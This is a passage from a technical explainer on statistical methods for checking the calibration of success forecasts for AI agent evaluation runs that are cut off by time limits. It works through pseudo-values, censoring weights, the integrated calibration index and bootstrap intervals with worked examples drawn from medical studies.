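| 8 | Still going at 10 hours | 0.571 | −0.278 |

The eight pseudo-values average 0.465, the same as the original estimate.

Run 1 ended before the evaluator had stopped any runs, so its pseudo-value is exactly 1. Run 6 has a value above 1 because it was one of only three runs under observation at hour 6, and those three also represented the runs that the evaluator had stopped. Removing run 6 takes away its own success and the credit that runs 2 and 5 received because of it. When run 7 is removed, run 6 becomes one of two remaining runs instead of one of three, so its success counts for more. The estimated total for the other seven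 runs is then 4.000, which is higher than the total for all eight, so run 7's pseudo-value is negative.

Therneau shows the same pattern in data on 23 leukaemia patients. Nobody left the study before month 13, so all the pseudo-values for being free of relapse at 12 months are 0 or 1. At 24 months, a patient whose follow-up ended at month 13 has a value of 0.786, and some others have values such as −0.112 and 1.031. With more data and moderate censoring, most values lie close to 0 or 1. In Therneau's analysis of a colon cancer trial with 929 patients, the values clustered around 0 and 1, though the largest was 1.4.

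### Why a single pseudo-value is not a probability

A value of 1.522 can't be a probability. The 0.389 for run 2 looks more plausible, and it is the estimated share of runs still unfinished at hour 2 that go on to succeed by hour 10. That share describes the group, so the pseudo-value would be 0.389 whether the agent in run 2 had one failing test left to fix or had made no progress at all.

A run's pseudo-value also depends on what happens in other runs. If run 6 had given a wrong answer, the pseudo-value of run 2 would have been 0.167, although nothing about run 2 would be different. If the evaluator stops a run before any run has ended, its pseudo-value equals the overall estimate, because removing that run doesn't change the estimate.

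What matters is the average over many runs with similar forecasts. Let Vᵢ be 1 if run i would succeed by the horizon and 0 otherwise, and let Zᵢ be its forecast. The condition that Overgaard and colleagues give for the method to work is

E(θ̂ᵢ | Zᵢ) ≈ E(Vᵢ | Zᵢ)

Among runs with the same forecast, the average pseudo-value should be close to the true probability of success. If it is, plotting average pseudo-values against forecasts gives a calibration curve.

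The method works only if pseudo-values can fall outside 0 to 1. Suppose a forecaster gives 100 runs a probability of 0.8 and another 100 runs a probability of 0.2, and both forecasts are exactly right. With 10 hours each, 80 of the high-forecast runs and 20 of the low-forecast runs would succeed. All successes come at hour 6, and no agent submits a wrong answer. The evaluator stops a random half of each group at hour 5. Of the 100 runs left, 40 high-forecast runs and 10 low-forecast runs succeed, so the estimate for the whole set is 0.50.

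The calculation does not use the forecasts, so every cut-off run has a pseudo-value of 0.5. This is too low for the high-forecast runs and too high for the low-forecast runs. Averaging within each group corrects the error, because each successful run has a value of about 1.5 and each failed run about −0.5. Among the high-forecast runs, 50 values of 0.5, 40 of 1.5 and 10 of −0.5 average 0.80. The low-forecast runs average 0.20.

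If an evaluator replaced 1.5 with 1 and −0.5 with 0 to make the values look like outcomes, the averages would become 0.65 and 0.35. A perfect forecaster's predictions would then appear much too extreme.

### From regression to calibration plots

Andersen, Klein and Rosthøj (2003) introduced pseudo-values in *Generalised linear models for correlated pseudo-observations, with applications to multi-state models* to study how the probability that a patient is in a given state at a given time depends on the patient's characteristics. The usual approach was to model the rate of each change of state separately, which makes the probability a complicated function of all the rates. Andersen and colleagues instead replaced each patient's incomplete outcome with a pseudo-value and fitted a regression to the probability directly. In their example, from bone marrow transplants, the state of interest was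 having acute graft-versus-host disease without having relapsed or died.

A calibration curve is also a regression, with the forecast as the only predictor. Two papers applied this idea in 2014. In one of them, *Tools for checking calibration of a Cox model in external validation*, Royston (2014) estimated individual event probabilities at several times and compared them with a model's predictions, using two datasets on a liver disease. Mozumder, Booth and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration of cause-specific absolute risk for external validation*, identify these estimates as pseudo-values.

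*Calibration plots for risk prediction models* (Gerds, Andersen and Kattan, 2014) extends the approach to competing outcomes. It uses pseudo-values for missing outcomes, smoothing because forecasts take a continuous range of values, and cross-validation (repeatedly fitting the model to part of the data and testing it on the rest) because researchers often have no separate test data. An evaluator whose forecaster has never seen the test runs needs only the pseudo-values and the smoothing.

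### Drawing the calibration curve

The evaluator first fixes a horizon, such as 24 hours, and collects a forecast made before each run started. Therneau notes that pseudo-value regression does not extend to predictors that change over time, so the method does not directly cover forecasts that an agent revises as it works. For several horizons, the evaluator has to calculate new pseudo-values and draw a new curve for each one.

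Next, the evaluator calculates the pseudo-values from the Aalen–Johansen estimator, so that wrong answers count as competing outcomes. Most of these values lie near 0 or 1, or somewhat outside that range, which makes a plot of them against the forecasts hard to read, so the evaluator has to smooth them.

*Using temporal recalibration to improve the calibration of risk prediction models* (Booth, Mozumder and colleagues, 2023) uses nearest-neighbour smoothing. To find the height of the curve at a forecast of 0.6, for example, this method averages the pseudo-values of runs with forecasts close to 0.6. The evaluator chooses how close those forecasts must be. A wide range can flatten real bends in the curve, while a narrow one leaves few runs in each average, so the curve follows chance variation.

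Mozumder and colleagues instead fit a restricted cubic spline, a flexible curve made of polynomial pieces. Many pseudo-values fall outside 0 to 1, and Therneau points out that ordinary logistic regression does not accept such outcomes. Mozumder and colleagues therefore use the S-shaped logistic function only for the fitted curve, which keeps the curve between 0 and 1.

The evaluator reads the result like any other calibration curve, but with more caution at the ends. In one simulation, Mozumder and colleagues tested a correct prediction model on 50,000 simulated patients, and the curve still moved away from the diagonal at the edge, where there was little information. They suggest that researchers may prefer not to draw the outermost parts. Booth and colleagues found that their models predicted too few deaths from causes other than cancer among the lowest-risk patients, but only 49 of the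 5,504 patients had a predicted risk below 0.05. A histogram of the forecasts under the curve shows which parts depend on few runs.

Booth and colleagues also fitted a model to colon cancer patients diagnosed between 1995 and 2004, then used the method to test its 10-year predictions on patients diagnosed in 2005. Survival had improved over the period, so the model overestimated the risk of death from colon cancer by 1.9 percentage points on average. Updating the model's underlying death rates with more recent data reduced the error to 0.7 points. A forecaster fitted to older agents' runs could have the opposite problem and underestimate newer agents' chances of completing a task.

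The curve also needs a margin of error. Pseudo-values do not follow any standard distribution, so Overgaard and colleagues recommend robust standard errors, which estimate the uncertainty from how widely the values scatter around the curve. They credit Jacobsen and Martinussen, among others, with showing in *A Note on the Large Sample Properties of Estimators* that these errors are slightly biased. In the cases studied, the errors were too large, which made the intervals a little wider than necessary. Some intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so more than 97% of the time, but only in fairly extreme scenarios.

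Repeated attempts at the same task matter more for agent evaluations. METR, for example, runs each task six times, and six attempts at one task provide less information than single attempts at six tasks. Therneau demonstrates a similar problem with two pseudo-values per leukaemia patient, one for each of two horizons. The standard error of the treatment effect was 0.142 when the analysis treated all the values as independent and 0.175 when it grouped them by patient. An evaluator can make the same correction by treating all the attempts at a task as one cluster.

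### The integrated calibration index

To compare several forecasters, an evaluator may want to summarise each curve in one number. The integrated calibration index (ICI) is the average distance between the curve and the forecasts:

ICI = (1/n) × sum of |c(pᵢ) − pᵢ| over all runs

Here pᵢ is the forecast for run i and c(pᵢ) is the height of the smoothed curve at that forecast. An ICI of zero means perfect calibration. In the first example, with 100 runs and no missing outcomes, the observed frequency matched the forecast for 40 runs, was 0.1 below it for 30 and was 0.2 below it for the other 30. The ICI is (40 × 0 + 30 × 0.1 + 30 × 0.2)/100, or 0.09.

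The index averages over runs, so a large error at probabilities the forecaster rarely predicts hardly affects it. *Graphical calibration curves and the integrated calibration index (ICI) for survival models* (Austin, Harrell and van Klaveren, 2020) therefore also reports E50 and E90, the median and 90th percentile of the distances that the index averages. In the example of 100 runs, E50 is 0.1 and E90 is 0.2.

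The ICI does not distinguish forecasts that are too high from forecasts that are too low, so the evaluator still has to look at the curve. Even a perfect forecaster rarely has an ICI of zero, because chance moves the curve off the diagonal and every deviation counts as positive. Chance tends to move the curve further when there are fewer runs, so it would be unfair to compare the ICI of a forecaster tested on 50 runs with that of one tested on 5,000.

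The ICI does not require pseudo-values. In *Graphical calibration curves and the integrated calibration index (ICI) for competing risk*, Austin, Putter and colleagues (2022) obtain the calibration curve by fitting a Fine–Gray model, a regression model for competing outcomes, with the forecast as its only predictor. An evaluator who uses this method has to accept the model's assumptions about how the forecast affects the timing of success.

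### When limits depend on the forecast

The standard version of the method makes a stronger assumption than the independent censoring described earlier. Bouaziz (2021), in *Fast approximations of pseudo-observations in the context of right-censoring and interval-censoring*, states it as

C ⊥ (T, Z)

The limit C has to be independent of both the completion time T and the forecast Z. Independence of T and C among runs with the same forecast is not enough.

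In the example with 200 runs, the correction for cut-off runs worked because the evaluator stopped the same share of high-forecast and low-forecast runs. If the evaluator instead stopped a random half of the high-forecast runs at hour 5 and none of the others, that would leave 50 high-forecast runs, of which 40 succeed, and 100 low-forecast runs, of which 20 succeed. The estimate for the whole set would be 60/150, or 0.40, although the true figure is 0.50.

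| Forecast | True frequency | Average pseudo-value, all runs together | Average pseudo-value, each forecast separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

The forecaster is perfect but appears too optimistic at both levels, with an ICI of 0.10. The evaluator randomly chose which high-forecast runs to stop, so the stopping was unrelated to how any particular run was going. The error arises only because high-forecast runs are underrepresented among those that continue past hour 5.

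Agent evaluations could easily have this problem, because an evaluator who allows more time for hard tasks will tend to give the shortest limits to the runs with the highest forecasts.

Calculating pseudo-values separately within groups of runs that have similar forecasts fixes this, as the last column of the table shows. Of the 50 high-forecast runs that continue, 40 succeed, so the group's estimate is 0.8 and each of its cut-off runs has a pseudo-value of 0.8 instead of 0.4. The low-forecast group has no cut-offs, so its pseudo-values are all 0 or 1. With this method, limits can differ between groups, as long as within each group they are independent of completion times and forecasts.

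Mozumder and colleagues use this approach when they check a model for one cause of death and treat deaths from other causes as cut-offs. They credit Andersen and Pohar Perme, in *Pseudo-observations in survival analysis*, with showing that grouping similar patients weakens the independence assumption. Each group has to be narrow enough that its runs are similar, but large enough to contain some successes. Mozumder and colleagues suggest ten groups of equal size as one possibility.

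Much larger studies can use more groups. *Predicting hypotension, syncope, and fracture risk in patients indicated for antihypertensive treatment* (Koshiaris, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculated pseudo-values within 50 groups, mainly to make them more stable. It tested 10-year predictions on 3.8 million patients, half of whom were followed for seven years or less. With 300 agent runs, 50 groups would contain six runs each, and many groups would have no run that reached the horizon. Five groups of 60 would be more realistic.

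The same study shows that pseudo-values can help to correct forecasts as well as check them, although the correction may not work on other data. Koshiaris and colleagues adjusted their models to fit the pseudo-values of the patients used to develop the models. When they tested the adjusted fracture model on the 3.8 million other patients, fractures were 13% more common than predicted. Without the adjustment, the difference would have been 4%.

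Another way to relax the assumption is to avoid pseudo-values. RDocumentation, a documentation website for the statistical language R, describes a calibration-plot function with an option to calculate the Aalen–Johansen estimate "locally like a running mean", using only cases with similar predictions for each point on the curve. Limits can then vary with the forecast, but the evaluator still has to choose how similar the predictions must be.

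Grouping by forecast does not help if limits depend on something else that affects completion. For example, two kinds of task might have the same average forecast but different limits and typical completion times. The evaluator could then group by kind of task as well. Therneau does something similar with lung cancer patients from several hospitals, because survival and length of follow-up may both differ between hospitals. Calculating pseudo-values within each hospital changed the estimate of how much longer women survived than men, over the first 2.5 years, from 0.32 to 0.45 years. That change is large enough to matter, but the standard errors were about 0.1, so it could partly be chance.

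There is some evidence that the standard version can tolerate a violation of its assumption. In *An Effective Meaningful Way to Evaluate Survival Models*, Qi, Kumar and colleagues (2023) used pseudo-values to estimate how far predicted survival times were from true ones, and found that the method worked well even when censoring depended on patients' characteristics. But they measured errors in time, averaged over all patients. In the 200-run example, the problem is that the shape of the calibration curve is distorted, which an average error in time might not reveal.

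None of these versions corrects the bias that arises when an evaluator stops runs because they look stuck.

### A faster calculation

The jackknife requires a separate estimate for each run. The infinitesimal jackknife avoids this by changing a run's weight very slightly instead of removing the run. Every run starts with a weight of 1, and wᵢ is the weight of run i. Therneau gives the approximate pseudo-value as

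θ̂ + n × ∂θ̂/∂wᵢ

The derivative ∂θ̂/∂wᵢ measures how fast the estimate changes as run i's weight increases. The evaluator can calculate it for every run from the original estimate, without repeating the analysis. For a plain mean, the derivative is (yᵢ − θ̂)/n, so the formula again returns yᵢ exactly. Bouaziz derives a closely related approximation, which becomes equivalent as the number of observations grows.

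With only eight runs, the two methods differ noticeably. The infinitesimal jackknife gives run 6 a value of 1.361 instead of 1.522, and runs 7 and 8 a value of −0.194 instead of −0.278. The values for runs 1 and 2 do not change, and the average is still 0.465. In larger samples, the methods give almost the same results. Therneau describes the difference as minuscule, except possibly for large outliers, and Bouaziz found the related approximation very accurate even in fairly small samples.

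Bouaziz developed the approximation mainly for machine learning, where data sets can contain millions of cases. An evaluator with a few thousand agent runs can use the ordinary jackknife, since the extra calculations take very little compute compared with the runs.

### Use on agent runs

No published study appears to have used pseudo-values to check the calibration of forecasts about agent runs. The evidence that the method works comes from mathematical theory, simulations and medical data.

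Evaluators could test pseudo-values by adapting an experiment by Qi and colleagues, who studied how well different measures work when some outcomes are missing. They took real survival data, removed everyone with an incomplete record, and imposed artificial cut-offs on the remaining people. Because they knew the true outcomes, they could compare each measure's result with the true error. An evaluator of agents could start with runs that all had generous limits, draw the calibration curve from their known outcomes, and then shorten some of the records as if those runs had been stopped early. Calculating pseudo-values from the shortened records would show how closely the method recovers the original curve, and how quickly it gets worse as the cut-offs come earlier or depend more on the forecast.

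## How does weighting binary outcomes work, and when is it better?

Weighting keeps the observed outcomes as ones and zeros but changes how much each one counts, whereas pseudo-values give every run a stand-in outcome. If an evaluator stops a random half of the runs still going at hour 5, each run that continues counts twice, once for itself and once for a similar run whose outcome is unknown.

### Weights for the eight runs

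A run's censoring weight is one divided by the probability that its outcome could be observed. The evaluator can estimate this probability with a Kaplan–Meier curve in which the cut-offs are the events. At each time tⱼ when the evaluator stops runs, let nⱼ be the number under observation and cⱼ the number stopped. The estimated probability that a run escapes being cut off before time t is

G(t) = product of (1 − cⱼ/nⱼ) over all cut-off times tⱼ < t

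A run that ends by itself at time Z, before the horizon h, gets weight 1/G(Z). A run still going at h gets weight 1/G(h). A run cut off before h gets weight zero.

In the eight-run example, seven runs are under observation when the evaluator stops run 2 at hour 2, so G falls to 6/7. Four are under observation when the evaluator stops run 5 at hour 5, so G falls to 6/7 × 3/4, or 9/14.

| Run | What happened | G | Weight | Weight × outcome |
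|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct at 1 hour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Cut off at 2 hours | – | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Correct at 3 hours | 6/7 | 7/6 | 7/6 |
| 4 | Wrong at 4 hours | 6/7 | 7/6 | 0 |
| 5 | Cut off at 5 hours | – | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | Correct at 6 hours | 9/14 | 14/9 | 14/9 |
| 7 | Still going at 10 hours | 9/14 | 14/9 | 0 |
| 8 | Still going at 10 hours | 9/14 | 14/9 | 0 |

The six positive weights add up to 1 + 2 × 7/6 + 3 × 14/9 = 8, so the six runs with a known status represent all eight. The last column adds up to 3.722, and dividing by eight gives 0.465, which is the Aalen–Johansen estimate.

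The two match because the Kaplan–Meier estimate is itself a weighted average of this kind, a result that van Klaveren, Austin and colleagues (2026) credit to Satten and Datta in *Locally Estimated Scatterplot Smoothing for Censored Survival Data*. Overgaard (2024) notes in *A comparison of Kaplan–Meier-based inverse probability of censoring weighted regression methods* that the same holds for other common estimators.

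The match generally disappears when G differs between kinds of run, as Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weighting Scheme and Construction in IPCW Survival Estimation*. They compare six ways of using the same weights to estimate the share of runs still unfinished. Two of the six use only runs whose ending was observed, which is dangerous when follow-up is limited. If runs 7 and 8 were still going at their 12-hour limits, nobody would have seen any run end after hour 10, and one of these two methods would estimate the unfinished share at 10 hours as zero. Subtracting the weighted share of runs that had ended by hour 10 from 1 gives the correct 0.389.

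### Why random limits still require weights

Pate, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) warn in *calibmsm* against dropping the cut-off runs and leaving the others unweighted, even if the evaluator set the limits at random. The evaluator can't cut off a run that has already ended, so runs that end quickly are more likely to have a known outcome.

In the earlier example with 1,000 runs and random limits of 5 and 12 hours, dropping the 250 cut-off runs gave a success rate of 0.53 instead of 0.50. Weighting corrects this by counting some runs more than once. The 500 runs that ended at hour 3 or 4 each count once. The evaluator stopped half of the 500 runs still going at hour 5, so each of the other 250 counts twice. With 300 early successes and 100 late ones, the success rate is (300 + 2 × 100) / 1,000 = 0.50.

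Each run's weight has to depend on when it ended. If all 750 runs with a known status had the 10-hour horizon's weight of 2, the weights would cancel out and the weighted average would still be 0.53.

When estimating G, the evaluator counts wrong answers as endings, not cut-offs. If the evaluator recorded run 4 as cut off at hour 4, the weight of run 6 would rise from 1.56 to 1.94 and the estimated success rate would be 0.514, the same error as in the Kaplan–Meier calculation. Software written for a single kind of event can make this mistake without warning. For example, the code that van Klaveren and colleagues published treats every record that stops before the horizon without an event as a cut-off. They leave competing outcomes to future research.

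### Two ways to draw the curve

To find the height of the calibration curve at a forecast of 0.6, the evaluator could average over the n runs with forecasts close to 0.6. If wᵢ is the weight of run i, and yᵢ is 1 for a correct result by the horizon and 0 otherwise, there are two ways to take the average:

Weighted regression: (sum of wᵢ × yᵢ) / (sum of wᵢ)

Weighted outcomes: (sum of wᵢ × yᵢ) / n

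For the eight runs together, both give 0.465 because the weights add up to eight. Within a group of runs with similar forecasts, the weights may not add up to the number of runs, so the results can differ.

The calibmsm package for R drops the cut-off runs and uses weighted regression to fit a smooth curve to the binary outcomes of the rest, with the forecast as the only predictor. The curve can be a local average or a logistic regression with a cubic spline. Pate and colleagues wrote the package for multistate models, which predict how patients move between states such as remission, relapse and death. An agent run that goes from unfinished to either correct or wrong is a simple case.

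Van Klaveren and colleagues keep every run in the analysis and give it a weighted outcome of 1/G if it succeeded by the horizon and 0 if it failed or was cut off. They smooth these outcomes with LOESS, a standard method that fits a simple curve to the points around each forecast and gives the nearest points the most influence. By default, each fit uses 75% of the data.

Van Klaveren and colleagues tested the method on simulated patients modelled on a trial of 1,800 people with heart disease. The predictions of death within 10 years had one of four patterns of calibration: perfect, too high by 0.05 on average, too extreme, or wrong in a way that varied along the curve. In one version, every patient had a 50% chance of being censored within 10 years. In the other, that chance rose with the predicted risk, from 30% to 100%, and the weights took the predicted risk into account. For each combination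 of calibration pattern and censoring, they drew 2,000 samples of 1,800 patients and compared the average estimated curve with the true one at 200 points.

| Calibration of the predictions | Mean bias, random censoring | Largest bias, random censoring | Coverage, random censoring | Mean bias, censoring rising with risk | Largest bias, censoring rising with risk | Coverage, censoring rising with risk |
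|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.003 | 0.009 | 95.1% | 0.003 | 0.025 | 96.3% |
| Too high | 0.002 | 0.027 | 95.0% | 0.002 | 0.032 | 96.3% |
| Too extreme | 0.003 | 0.018 | 94.9% | 0.002 | 0.050 | 96.1% |
| Wrong in a varying way | 0.004 | 0.051 | 95.0% | 0.003 | 0.074 | 96.1% |

The biases are absolute values, and coverage is how often a 95% interval contained the true value. The average bias is negligible, but the largest errors are big enough to matter. With the varying pattern and random censoring, they occurred at the highest predictions. Few agent evaluations have 1,800 runs, and the simulation did not include smaller samples or competing outcomes.

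### When cut-offs vary with the forecast

The calculations above used the same G for all eight runs. If the evaluator stops high-forecast runs more often than others, that G is wrong for both groups, and how much this matters depends on when the cut-offs happen.

The table below uses the earlier example of 200 runs with correct forecasts of 0.8 and 0.2, where the evaluator stops a random half of the unfinished high-forecast runs at hour 5 and stops no other runs. In the original version, all the successes come at hour 6, after the cut-offs, and in a second version they all come at hour 3, before the cut-offs. The table shows the estimated success rates when the evaluator calculates the weights or pseudo-values from all 200 runs together.

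| Method | Successes at hour 6, forecast 0.8 | Successes at hour 6, forecast 0.2 | Successes at hour 3, forecast 0.8 | Successes at hour 3, forecast 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted regression | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Weighted outcomes | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Pseudo-values | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

When successes come at hour 6, every run that continues has a weight of 4/3, but the right weight would be 2 for high-forecast runs and 1 for the others. This error cancels out in weighted regression, which divides by the sum of the weights, but not in weighted outcomes, which divide by the number of runs.

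When successes occur at hour 3, they all correctly have a weight of 1, and only the failures have the wrong weights. This doesn't affect weighted outcomes, because a failure contributes zero whatever its weight, but weighted regression includes the failures' weights in its denominator. Overgaard finds the same pattern in a general approximation of the bias. Early errors in G cause little bias in weighted regression, provided the curve has the right shape, while errors close to the horizon cause little bias in the other two methods.

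All three methods give 0.80 and 0.20 in both versions if the evaluator calculates separately for each forecast. When forecasts take many values, van Klaveren and colleagues instead fit a Cox model, a regression model for the rate of an event. Here the event is being cut off, and the predictor is a flexible function of the forecast. They suggest a likelihood ratio test to check whether the forecast needs to be in the model.

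They also show what happens without this step. They added artificial censoring to the real data on heart patients, rising from zero at age 30 to 50% at age 80, and then plotted the risk of death against age. When the weights ignored age, the curve moved away from the Kaplan–Meier estimates for the youngest and oldest patients, but it was close to them again once the weights depended on age.

A model for the weights can also include other predictors, such as the kind of task and the agent. This is the main advantage of weighting over pseudo-values, which would need a separate group for each combination. Very small groups can make the intervals unreliable. In Overgaard's simulations with 64 observations, 95% intervals based on pseudo-values contained the true value 90% of the time without grouping, but only 73% of the time with 32 groups of two. With the same groups, intervals from weighted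 regression and weighted outcomes contained it 84% and 87% of the time, which is also too low.

However, the model for the weights has to be right. By default, calibmsm uses a Cox model in which each predictor has a linear effect on the logarithm of the censoring rate. Pate and colleagues call this highly restrictive and strongly recommend that users supply their own weights.

### Very large weights

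Weighting works only if every kind of run has some chance of being observed to the horizon, a requirement called positivity. If every hard task has a five-hour limit, no hard run can be observed to hour 10 to represent those that were cut off, and using weights estimated from easy tasks would hide this lack of data. Limits set in advance often cause this problem, so they need to be handled separately.

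Even when positivity holds, a run's chance of being observed may be very small. Suppose 100 of 200 runs succeed at hour 1 and the other 100 are unfinished at hour 5, when the evaluator can continue only five of them. Each of the five has a weight of 20. If one succeeds, the estimated success rate is (100 + 20)/200, or 0.60. If two succeed, it is 0.70, so a single run changes the estimate by 10 percentage points.

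Analysts often cap the weights to prevent this. The default maximum in calibmsm is 10, and *Comparing survival prediction models with sharp bounds on Brier-risk differences* (2026) keeps the estimated probability of remaining uncensored at or above 0.02, which caps the weights at 50. A cap makes the estimate more stable but introduces bias. In the example with one late success, reducing the weights from 20 to 10 would change the estimate from 0.60 to 0.73 (110/150) with weighted regression and to 0.55 (110/200) with weighted outcomes. A cap also does not correct a bad model for the weights. An evaluator who caps the weights should draw the curve with several caps and check whether its shape changes.

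### Weights compared with pseudo-values

When all the assumptions hold, the choice between the methods depends mostly on variance, meaning how much the estimate would change from one sample to another. Overgaard compared them in 10,000 simulated data sets for each setting. The aim was to estimate the difference between two equally large groups in the probability that the event happened by the horizon, which was 1/2 in one group and 1/6 in the other. Censoring either happened at a constant rate or affected half the observations at one moment, 20% or 80% of the way to the horizon. The table gives the variance with 800 observations, multiplied by 800.

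| Censoring | Weighted regression | Weighted outcomes | Pseudo-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early (20% of the way) | 1.48 | 1.81 | 1.48 |
| Late (80% of the way) | 1.18 | 1.05 | 1.02 |
| Constant rate | 1.62 | 1.69 | 1.46 |

With early censoring, weighted outcomes would need about 22% more observations to be as precise as either of the other methods. With late censoring, weighted regression would need about 16% more than pseudo-values. The reason is the same as in the previous example. Even when limits are random, the share of runs cut off differs by chance between high and low forecasts, and this difference affects the methods in the same way as a systematic one.

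Pseudo-values do well throughout this table, but the table covers the difference between two groups, while a calibration curve shows the level in each. In a theoretical calculation with the same two probabilities, Overgaard found that pseudo-values were never the most precise method for the level in the low-risk group. Weighted regression was most precise if the censoring came before about 55% of the period had passed, and weighted outcomes were most precise after that. He concludes that none of the three methods has the lowest variance in general.

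*Calibration plots for multistate risk predictions models* (Pate, Sperrin and colleagues, 2023) gives the main comparison for whole calibration curves. It uses a simulation to compare weighted regression with pseudo-values calculated within 20 groups of similar predicted risk. The simulation modelled breast cancer after surgery, with five states including recurrence and death, and predicted each patient's state after seven years. An average patient had a 40% chance of being censored by then. Censoring was either random or linked, weakly or strongly, to the patient characteristics that determined the outcome. Some predictions were exactly right, and others were too high or too low by a known amount.

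With 200,000 simulated patients and random censoring, both methods recovered the true curves. With strongly linked censoring, they were still accurate over most of the range, except at predictions that few patients had. Each method was more accurate than the other for some of the states.

Pate and colleagues also varied the weights. Leaving both relevant patient characteristics out of the censoring model added only a little bias. Using no weights, however, added a lot of bias to estimates of average calibration, the difference between the mean prediction and the overall event rate. Most of the benefit of weighting in this simulation therefore seems to have come from correcting for the fact that finished cases can no longer be censored, and even a crude censoring model makes that correction.

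The simulation may have favored pseudo-values because the same combination of characteristics determined both the outcomes and the censoring. Patients with similar predicted risks of death therefore had similar chances of being censored, so grouping by prediction could remove almost all of the problem. Weights work better when limits also depend on something else that affects success, such as the price of the AI model, because the model used to estimate the weights can include it.

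Pate and colleagues also studied average calibration in smaller samples, drawing 1,000 samples of 3,000 patients, and later of 1,500. They compared weighted regression with Aalen–Johansen estimates calculated within the 20 risk groups. The two had similar bias, but the grouped estimates varied much more under strongly linked censoring. The comparison did not include calibration curves based on pseudo-values, so it does not show whether those curves also vary more.

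The two methods can also disagree on real data. In the calibmsm article, Pate and colleagues checked five-year predictions for blood cancer patients who had received a transplant. The curves were similar for most outcomes, but for one, having had an adverse event and not yet recovered, the predictions looked well calibrated with pseudo-values and too low with weights. Replacing the Cox model used for the weights with a more flexible one changed little. However, patients who had had an adverse event seemed less likely to be censored afterwards, and the weights could not reflect this because they depended only on what was known at the time of the transplant. Pate and colleagues thought the weighted curve was probably the biased one. The same problem arises with agent runs if the chance of being stopped changes with the agent's progress, and fixing it requires a different kind of weight.

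They recommend using both methods and investigating any disagreement. For agent runs this takes almost no extra work, because both methods use the same records. If the curves differ and the evaluator has to choose, weighting is better when limits depend on several recorded features of the task or agent and there are too few runs to group by all of them. Pseudo-values are better when limits are unrelated to the forecast, or related only to the forecast, because they then require no model of the cut-offs.

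### Checking all three outcomes together

A forecaster may give separate probabilities for a correct result, a wrong result and a run that is still unfinished at the horizon. The evaluator could draw a weighted curve for each outcome, but if each curve comes from its own logistic regression, a run's estimated frequencies may not add up to 1. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Specific Multinomial Logistic Regression for Competing Risks*, discuss this problem in a study of early menopause, which can result from ovarian failure or from surgery. They solve it with multinomial logistic regression, which estimates all the outcome probabilities at once and forces them to add up to 1. They developed versions with weighted regression and with weighted outcomes.

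The calibmsm package offers a similar regression for checking calibration, which can reveal errors that a single curve misses. Suppose a forecaster gives 200 runs a 0.5 probability of success. It assigns the other 0.5 to a wrong answer in 100 of the runs, and to running out of time in the other 100. If 30 runs in the first group succeed and 70 in the second, the overall success rate is 0.5, so an ordinary calibration curve shows no error. The multinomial regression would separate the two groups because it uses the forecast probabilities of all three outcomes as predictors. It produces a cloud of points instead of a curve, since runs with the same forecast of success can have different estimated frequencies of success.

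This kind of regression needs enough runs with each outcome. If no run in a group ends in a wrong answer, ordinary logistic regression has no finite estimate for that group. Zhou and colleagues add a Firth correction, a penalty that keeps the estimates finite and reduces the bias from rare outcomes.

### Confidence intervals

Pate and colleagues recommend using the bootstrap to calculate intervals for weighted regression curves. The evaluator draws a new set of runs at random from the original ones, with replacement, so some runs appear several times and others not at all. The evaluator then re-estimates the weights, fits a new curve and records its height at a fixed list of forecasts. After many repetitions (Pate and colleagues used 200), the middle 95% of the heights at each forecast form the interval.

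For pseudo-values, they recommend a formula for the standard error instead, because recalculating the pseudo-values in every repetition is slow. Weights are faster than pseudo-values for drawing a single curve but slower for calculating the interval, though neither method takes long with a few hundred agent runs.

There are also formulas for weighted curves, but Pate and colleagues object that robust standard errors tend to be too large, and that treating the estimated weights as known makes the interval too narrow. Overgaard's results contradict the second objection, at least for weights from a Kaplan–Meier curve. He proves that in large samples the usual robust formula, which treats the weights as known, gives standard errors that are too large or exactly right.

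Surprisingly, estimated weights can give more precise estimates than known ones. Suppose each of 100 runs has a 50% chance of being stopped at hour 5, before any has ended. By chance, 45 continue, and 36 of those succeed. With the true weight of 2, the weighted-outcome estimate is 72/100, or 0.72. With the estimated weight of 100/45, it is 0.80, the success rate among the runs that continued, because the estimated weight corrects for 55 runs being stopped instead of the expected 50.

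These intervals apply to one forecast at a time. Van Klaveren and colleagues report coverage of about 95%, averaged over 200 points on the curve. The chance that the band contains the whole true curve is lower, so a short stretch where the band misses the diagonal is weak evidence of miscalibration.

An evaluator with six attempts at each task should bootstrap by drawing whole tasks at random and keeping all the attempts at each task together. Standard software generally assumes that cases are independent. For example, the R package pmcalibration, which Rhodes documents in *Calibration Curves for Clinical Prediction Models*, resamples individual pairs of forecasts and outcomes. The weights can still come from one curve for all runs, recalculated in each bootstrap repetition. *Competing risks regression for clustered survival data* (2021) pools observations in this way to estimate G when patients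 belong to groups.

Correlation between attempts at the same task can make the confidence interval much wider. Suppose an agent attempts each of 50 tasks six times, with no cut-offs and an overall success rate of 0.60. If the attempts were independent, the 95% interval would be about 0.60 ± 0.06. If the outcomes of two attempts at the same task have a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 1 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.5 times as large, and the interval is about 0.60 ± 0.10. The 300 runs then provide as much information as 86 independent ones. Resampling by task accounts for the correlation without requiring the evaluator to know it, but it needs a reasonable number of tasks. With only ten, the interval would be unreliable however many times the agent attempted each one.

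## What changes when every limit is set in advance?

Many evaluators set each run's maximum length before it starts and don't change it. They therefore know the limit for every run, including those that finished before reaching it. Statisticians call this kind of cutoff administrative censoring. A typical example is a medical study that closes on a fixed date.

### One limit for every run

If every run has the same limit, no outcome is missing at any horizon up to that limit, because each run either ended before the horizon or reached it. Every censoring weight is 1, every pseudo-value is 0 or 1, and the evaluator can draw an ordinary calibration curve.

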